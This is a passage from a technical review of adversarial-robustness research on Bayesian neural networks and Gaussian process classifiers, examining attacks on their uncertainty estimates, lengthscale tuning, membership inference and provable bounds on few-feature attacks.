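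Most attacks use the slope of the loss, which measures the network's error, to decide how to change the input. In the limiting case, the loss is zero everywhere on the data manifold, so any slope must be perpendicular to the manifold. For each network with such a slope, another makes the same predictions on the data but has the opposite slope. If the prior favors neither network, their slopes cancel in the BNN's average, and the attacker has no direction to follow.

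This argument had a gap, because even if each network has an opposite partner, the partners may not carry equal weight in total. A follow-up by the same six researchers, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), addresses this and describes the earlier result as a conjecture. It proves that the slopes cancel for Gaussian processes, and so for infinitely wide BNNs, if the data lie in a linear subspace, such as a plane through the origin of a larger space.

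Suppose an attacker takes an input in the subspace containing all the training points and moves it a distance r at a right angle to that subspace. By Pythagoras, its squared distance to every training point grows by r². With an RBF kernel, every similarity therefore shrinks by the same factor, exp(−r²/2l²), and so does the latent mean. The mean moves toward zero but never changes sign, so the label cannot flip, and the variance of a Gaussian process regression rises, as the advocates of uncertainty had hoped.

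It doesn't stop the HCLU attack, though, because an attacker can move within the subspace toward the other class. In the two-point example, the whole path from 0.2 to 1.8 lies on the line through the training points. Real images also allow such moves, because a linear subspace that contains a 3 and an 8 contains every blend of the two, and most blends are not digits. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately on curved manifolds, since nearby training points matter most, but they have not proved it.

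Their experiments looked promising. On MNIST, with changes limited to 0.1 per pixel, PGD failed on 33% of images for an ordinary network, 51% for variational inference and 86% for HMC. The HMC network was less accurate on clean images, at 91% compared with 98%. An attack that estimates gradients from queries was also less effective against BNNs.

In the 2020 results, however, an HMC network on MNIST kept 97% accuracy under PGD but only 85% under random noise of the same size. The noise was within the attacker's limit, so PGD had missed some successful attacks, and the network's accuracy against the best possible attack was at most 85%.

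Feng and colleagues traced such results to the attack code. A BNN already outputs probabilities, but the code applied the softmax to them again. With ten classes, this reduces a score of 100% to 23% and weakens the signal the attack follows. The code also averaged the slopes of the individual networks instead of taking the slope of the averaged prediction. In addition, very large outputs made many slopes exactly zero. After corrections, accuracy under PGD was 2.2% for HMC and 0.07% for variational inference.

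Those figures aren't directly comparable with the original 97% and 94%, although Feng and colleagues compare them. Carbone's team used a limit of 0.1, and the corrected attack appears to have used 0.3, so part of the drop comes from a stronger attacker. A more useful comparison uses new networks at the 0.3 limit, where HMC kept 0.6% accuracy and an ordinary network kept 1.1%. At smaller limits, results varied widely with the training settings, and Feng and colleagues saw no marked advantage for BNNs. They do not dispute the theorem. Bortolussi and colleagues accept that well-designed attacks easily fool detectors based on BNN uncertainty, so the two groups disagree about the accuracy of BNN labels under attack, not about Grosse's main point.

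### Damaging uncertainty without changing the label

An attacker can also corrupt a network's uncertainty without changing any of its predicted labels. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, lowered a network's confidence in its correct answers and raised its confidence in its mistakes. This differs from Grosse's claim because the attack creates no new errors, but it undermines the same rejection rules. A user who accepts only the most confident predictions will accept more of the existing mistakes.

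They tested the attack on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Their main measure was the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all possible acceptance thresholds. For ResNet50, a standard network, the attack raised this rate from 7.0% to 43.7% and left overall accuracy unchanged at 76%. It changed each pixel value by at most 0.005 of its range, little more than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

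Other uncertainty measures also failed, though some less severely. At the same limit, the error measure for MobileNetV2, a smaller network, rose from 9.0% to 23.7% with the softmax score and from 9.5% to 21.3% with Monte Carlo dropout. For an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks, the error measure rose from 6.4% to 27.9% when the attacker's networks had the same design and to 18.2% when they had other designs. Averaging over several models helped, but not nearly enough to restore the original performance.

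In these tests the attacker could get only labels from the target and had to prepare the changes on substitute networks. The substitutes and the targets were trained on the same data, as in Grosse's experiments. The attacker also needed the true label of each image to know whether to raise or lower confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this requirement makes large-scale attacks harder, although another accurate model could supply most of the labels.

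Attackers may also want to make a model uncertain about every input. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that orders more tests whenever a model is unsure about a patient. An attacker who makes the model unsure about everyone could overload the hospital without causing any wrong diagnoses. A rejection rule doesn't protect against this attack, because the attacker wants the model to reject inputs.

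Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs with their correct labels, also protects its uncertainty estimates. They reason that such networks make less confident predictions, which narrows the range of uncertainty values an attacker can reach with an input change of a given size. They support this with a theoretical analysis and tests on publicly available robust models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Galil and El-Yaniv had reached the opposite conclusion after testing an adversarially trained model and finding that the training gave no significant protection against their attack.

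Both findings could be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose a network gives a correct answer 60% confidence and a wrong one 55%. An attacker who can move each value by only three points can still rank the wrong answer above the correct one. Adversarial training may therefore help a system that compares uncertainty with a fixed threshold more than one that accepts a fixed share of predictions, starting with the most confident. There is even less evidence for Bayesian models, since Ledda and colleagues note that robust models with principled estimates of epistemic uncertainty are hard to find.

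## What defenses remain once uncertainty can be fooled?

If an attacker can control a classifier's uncertainty, the defender can still try to make the label harder to change. Grosse worked with Michael T. Smith and Michael Backes on two ways to do this for Gaussian process classifiers. One is to tune the lengthscale, looking for the value that makes attacks least effective. The other is to prove that an attacker who changes only a few features cannot make the classifier switch from confidently giving one label to confidently giving the opposite one.

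### Tuning the lengthscale

A short lengthscale lets the latent mean rise and fall steeply between training points, and a long one keeps it flat. In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2021) compared the two settings under several kinds of attack on eight tasks, including Android malware, forged banknotes and photographed house numbers. For each task they trained two GPCs with different lengthscales but similar accuracy. On 1 versus 9, for example, lengthscales of 1 and 8 gave accuracies of 98.3% and 99.5%.

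The short lengthscale mostly did better, although Grosse and her colleagues had expected the long one to be safer because an attacker needs a larger change to get the same effect on a flat surface. The short lengthscale gave more adversarial examples their original label, especially FGSM examples with a step above 0.01. The long lengthscale did better against optimized attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. A longer draft of the paper, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018), offers an explanation based on two-dimensional data. With a short lengthscale, the boundary between the classes is irregular, so an attack that takes many small steps can find a place where the boundary is close to the input.

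The team built the adversarial examples on neural networks, a linear SVM and a separate GPC, so that the examples would not favor either lengthscale. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out attacks aimed directly at the tuned GPC. The tests did not include the HCLU attack, which had beaten the GPC almost every time. The caption of the paper's main figure also contradicts the text about the direction of the differences. The text is probably right, since the paper's conclusions agree with it.

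Grosse and colleagues also let the GPC refuse to answer when its latent mean was zero, which happens far from the training data. This made no difference with a long lengthscale and usually helped with a short one. In the two-point example, suppose an attacker moves from 0.2 to 3.7 in a single step, overshooting the training point at 2. With a lengthscale of 3, the mean at 3.7 is 1.93 and the GPC confidently gives the wrong label, but with a lengthscale of 0.5, the mean is 0.003, so the GPC has practically no evidence for either class and can refuse.

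Refusing can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. On Android malware, it lowered the short-lengthscale GPC's accuracy on ordinary apps from 94% to 54.4%. On the other tasks, the drop was at most about three percentage points.

A short lengthscale also creates a privacy problem. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a record was in the training data. The team gave the attacker much of the training data, labeled as such, and trained a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) to recognize members from the GPC's outputs. The attack generally worked better against short lengthscales, because each training point then affects only its immediate surroundings. In the two-point example with a lengthscale of 0.2, the variance is zero at a training point but 0.63 at a distance of 0.2 from it. With a lengthscale of 3, the variance at that distance is below 0.001, so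 it barely distinguishes a nearby point from a training point.

The pattern reversed on both malware datasets, and the attack never worked on the spam or banknote data. On house numbers, the long lengthscale protected the training data when the attacker saw only the mean prediction, but not when the attacker also saw the variance. A system that reports its uncertainty to users may therefore reveal more about its training data.

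A long lengthscale is easier for an attacker to discover than a short one. The attacker trains GPCs with many lengthscales and picks the one whose outputs best match the victim's. This finds the value reliably when the attacker has the victim's training data, because GPC training is deterministic. With partly or entirely different data, it worked reasonably well for long lengthscales and mostly failed for short ones. The paper reports an error of 0.6% to 0.8% for long lengthscales, but its examples, 17.28 for a true value of 16 and 2.16 for a true value of 2, are off by 8%. An attacker who knows the lengthscale could build a closer copy of the classifier and use it to prepare adversarial examples, though the team did not test this.

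### A safe classifier that cannot learn

The paper also argues that no setting can solve the problem completely. The argument starts with a classifier that has no adversarial examples by construction. Each training point is surrounded by a ball so small that everything inside it truly belongs to that point's class. The classifier gives that label inside the ball and no label outside the balls. An attacker can only get a different label by moving the input into a ball of another class, where the new label is correct.

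A Gaussian process behaves this way if it can refuse to answer and no input is similar to two training points at once. But then the training points have zero similarity to each other, and K becomes the identity matrix. The latent mean for a new input is the label of the one nearby training point, multiplied by the input's similarity to it. The classifier never combines evidence from several training points, which is what Grosse and colleagues mean when they say it cannot learn. It can still label a new input that falls inside a training point's ball, and the 2018 draft notes that with unlimited data the balls might cover everything. With a realistic amount of data, it would probably refuse most new inputs. The draft also points out that anyone who can add a single training point controls the label throughout that point's ball.

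The paper's theorem states that when training points influence each other, the Gaussian process "potentially" classifies inputs outside the balls. Suppose the training points at 0 and 2 both have the label +1, the lengthscale is 1, and the model classifies an input only when the mean is above 0.8. Each training point alone produces a mean above 0.8 up to a distance of 0.67. Together they produce a mean of 1.07 at position 1, so the model classifies an input there even though it is outside both balls.

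That answer may well be correct. If the class extends from 0 to 2, the model has generalized, but if inputs at 1 belong to the other class, an attacker has an error to exploit. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it shows that the guarantee no longer covers such inputs, but not that the model mislabels them. The 2018 draft says only that generalization leads to answers in areas that "might enable" attacks. The published paper concludes that any Gaussian process that has learned is vulnerable, which the proof doesn't establish.

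Gal and Smith's idealized network also relies on balls around the training points, but the architecture they assume lets one training image cover all its variants, which an ordinary RBF kernel does not do.

### A limit on what a few features can do

In their 2019 preprint, which became the 2023 journal article, Smith and colleagues proved a limit, the adversarial bound, on how far the latent mean can move when an attacker changes a few features by any amount. They measured attacks by the number of features changed (the L0 measure) because a real attacker often controls only part of the input. Stickers on a road sign, for instance, change only some of the pixels a camera records. The bound holds for every starting point in the permitted range of inputs, whereas most earlier guarantees covered only a small region around a given point. According to the journal version, Grosse proposed the initial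 concept, and Smith devised the method and the proofs.

The researchers wanted to rule out confident misclassification, in which an input moves from a confident label to the opposite label, also held with confidence. They sort the training points by latent mean and use the 5th and 95th percentiles as thresholds for confidence. With a fixed threshold, such as a probability of 95%, a designer could flatten the classifier until no input reached it and call the classifier safe. The percentile thresholds adjust to each classifier, but they can end up very close together. On one synthetic task they are 0.321 apart, a difference of at most 8 percentage points in predicted probability, so a "confident misclassification" there could be a small shift around fifty-fifty.

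To compute the bound, the algorithm starts with one feature. The latent mean is a weighted sum of similarities, and the RBF kernel is a product with one factor per feature, so changing a single feature changes only one factor in each term. The algorithm can then calculate the most that each training point could add to the mean. This leaves a weighted sum of kernels over the remaining features. It finds an upper limit for this sum by evaluating it on a grid and allowing for peaks between the grid points. With many features, it first projects the training points onto a few dimensions. Projection can only bring points closer together, so it can raise the limit but never make it too low.

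Adding the largest single-feature limits gives a limit for two, three or more features. If the limit for two features is smaller than the gap between the thresholds, the attacker has to change at least three.

This method is pessimistic because it adds up increases that may occur in different places. In one illustration, it gives a limit of 4 for four separate bumps in a row, although no single move raises the mean by more than about 1. Dividing the range into three slices and considering a move's start and end separately lowers the limit for a move across all three to about 1.5.

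The preprint gives an example with three features, 200 training points in two clusters, and a lengthscale of 2. The thresholds are −2.03 and 1.94, so a confident misclassification requires a change of 3.97 in the latent mean. The algorithm examined pairs of features directly and found that changing two can move the mean by at most 3.94, so the attacker has to change all three. The largest shift found in a search of a million two-feature changes was 3.49, so the true maximum for two features is between 3.49 and 3.94.

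The guarantee holds by a margin of less than 1% and covers only the full distance between the thresholds. An input that starts at −2.03 needs a change of just over 2.03 to get the wrong label, and the bound does not rule that out for an attacker with two features.

### How strong is the guarantee in practice?

Smith and colleagues compared the GPC with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, training each on 100 points. The table shows how many features an attacker has to change, according to the guarantee, at the best settings they report. A value of 1 means no protection.

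| Task | Features used | GPC | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 versus 5, 8×8 pixels | 43 | 3 | 2 |
| Credit approval | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| Banknote forgery | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Spam | 57 | 1 | 1 |

Both versions of the paper report that the GPC was also more accurate than logistic regression on the digits, at over 80% compared with about 70%. This advantage is doubtful, because logistic regression scores 84.5% elsewhere in the preprint on what appears to be the same task, a figure the journal version omits. The score of about 70% may come from the stronger regularization that logistic regression needed for its two-pixel guarantee. The GPC's accuracy also depended on its settings, and was 68.5% in another experiment on the task with a lengthscale of 4.

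On some easy tasks the guarantee was much stronger. For full-size images of 0 and 1, a GPC with a lengthscale of 10 classified all the test images correctly, and an attacker would have to change at least 76 pixels to fool it. With settings chosen by maximum likelihood, the usual method, the guarantee for 0 versus 1 was only three pixels, and an attack succeeded by changing five.

The method works only for two classes, and the bound gets looser as the number of training points grows, so for larger data sets the researchers replaced the training points with a few inducing points that summarize them. On the credit data, going from two inducing points to ten raised accuracy from 79% to 82%. It also raised the limit for a single feature from 1.62 to 70.77, while the gap between the thresholds shrank from 2.28 to 1.33. The looseness of the bound only partly explains the higher limit, since a search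 of five million input pairs confirmed that changing one feature was enough to fool the more detailed models.

The guarantee does not use the variance, but it still holds for predictions that do, because the variance only pulls the probability toward one half. Smith and colleagues add that using the variance would help little, since the latent mean is usually near zero where the uncertainty is high.

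The bound covers large changes to a few features, so it doesn't protect against the HCLU attack, which keeps the L2 length of the change small and can alter every pixel slightly, as FGSM does. This difference may also explain why long lengthscales usually strengthened the guarantee but did worse against one-step attacks in the tuning experiments.

*Killing Four Birds*, published at the International Conference on Pattern Recognition (ICPR), states that fixed security guarantees are "opposed to learning". Its theorem concerns a classifier that outputs a label only where that label is certain to be correct, so it doesn't contradict the adversarial bound, which doesn't guarantee correct labels. The bound uses the smoothness of the latent mean to show that the two confident regions are at least a certain number of feature changes apart, and a model that generalizes can have this property. Grosse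 and colleagues cite the bound as related work.

### Grosse's verdicts on uncertainty

In 2018, Grosse and colleagues considered uncertainty effective only against conventional or uninformed attackers, and called such a defense "security-by-obscurity". In their 2019 workshop version, they dropped this condition and ruled out uncertainty as a defense. Grosse gave the same advice in her 2020 thesis, directly after discussing how adversarial examples transfer between models.

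However, the journal article on the adversarial bound, which Grosse co-wrote, still says that uncertainty can help detect "off-the-shelf" attacks, so her position did not simply harden over time. In 2022 she gave a talk, *On the Limitations of Bayesian Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, at a NeurIPS workshop for ideas that had turned out worse than expected. In the abstract, she writes that uncertainty is easy to fool once the attacker adapts the optimization to it, and that transfer makes this possible without access to the model.

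The first part of that statement fits the evidence best, because it specifies the attacker, and both the HCLU results and those of Feng and colleagues support it. The claim about transfer is weaker, since Grosse's attacker had the victim's training data. Even the 2018 wording somewhat overstates the defense's strength, because the L2 attack sometimes got past the rejection rule without being designed to. The flat claim that uncertainty cannot be used is too pessimistic, since catching careless attackers has some value if the defender doesn't rely on it.

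According to the abstract, the paper also discusses how necessary it is to defend against adversarial examples in practice, and what researchers need to evaluate defenses properly. The need for defense depends on what real attackers can change. The adversarial bound assumes an attacker who controls a few features completely, and the HCLU attack assumes one who can adjust all of them. Neither paper studied real attackers to see which assumption is more accurate.
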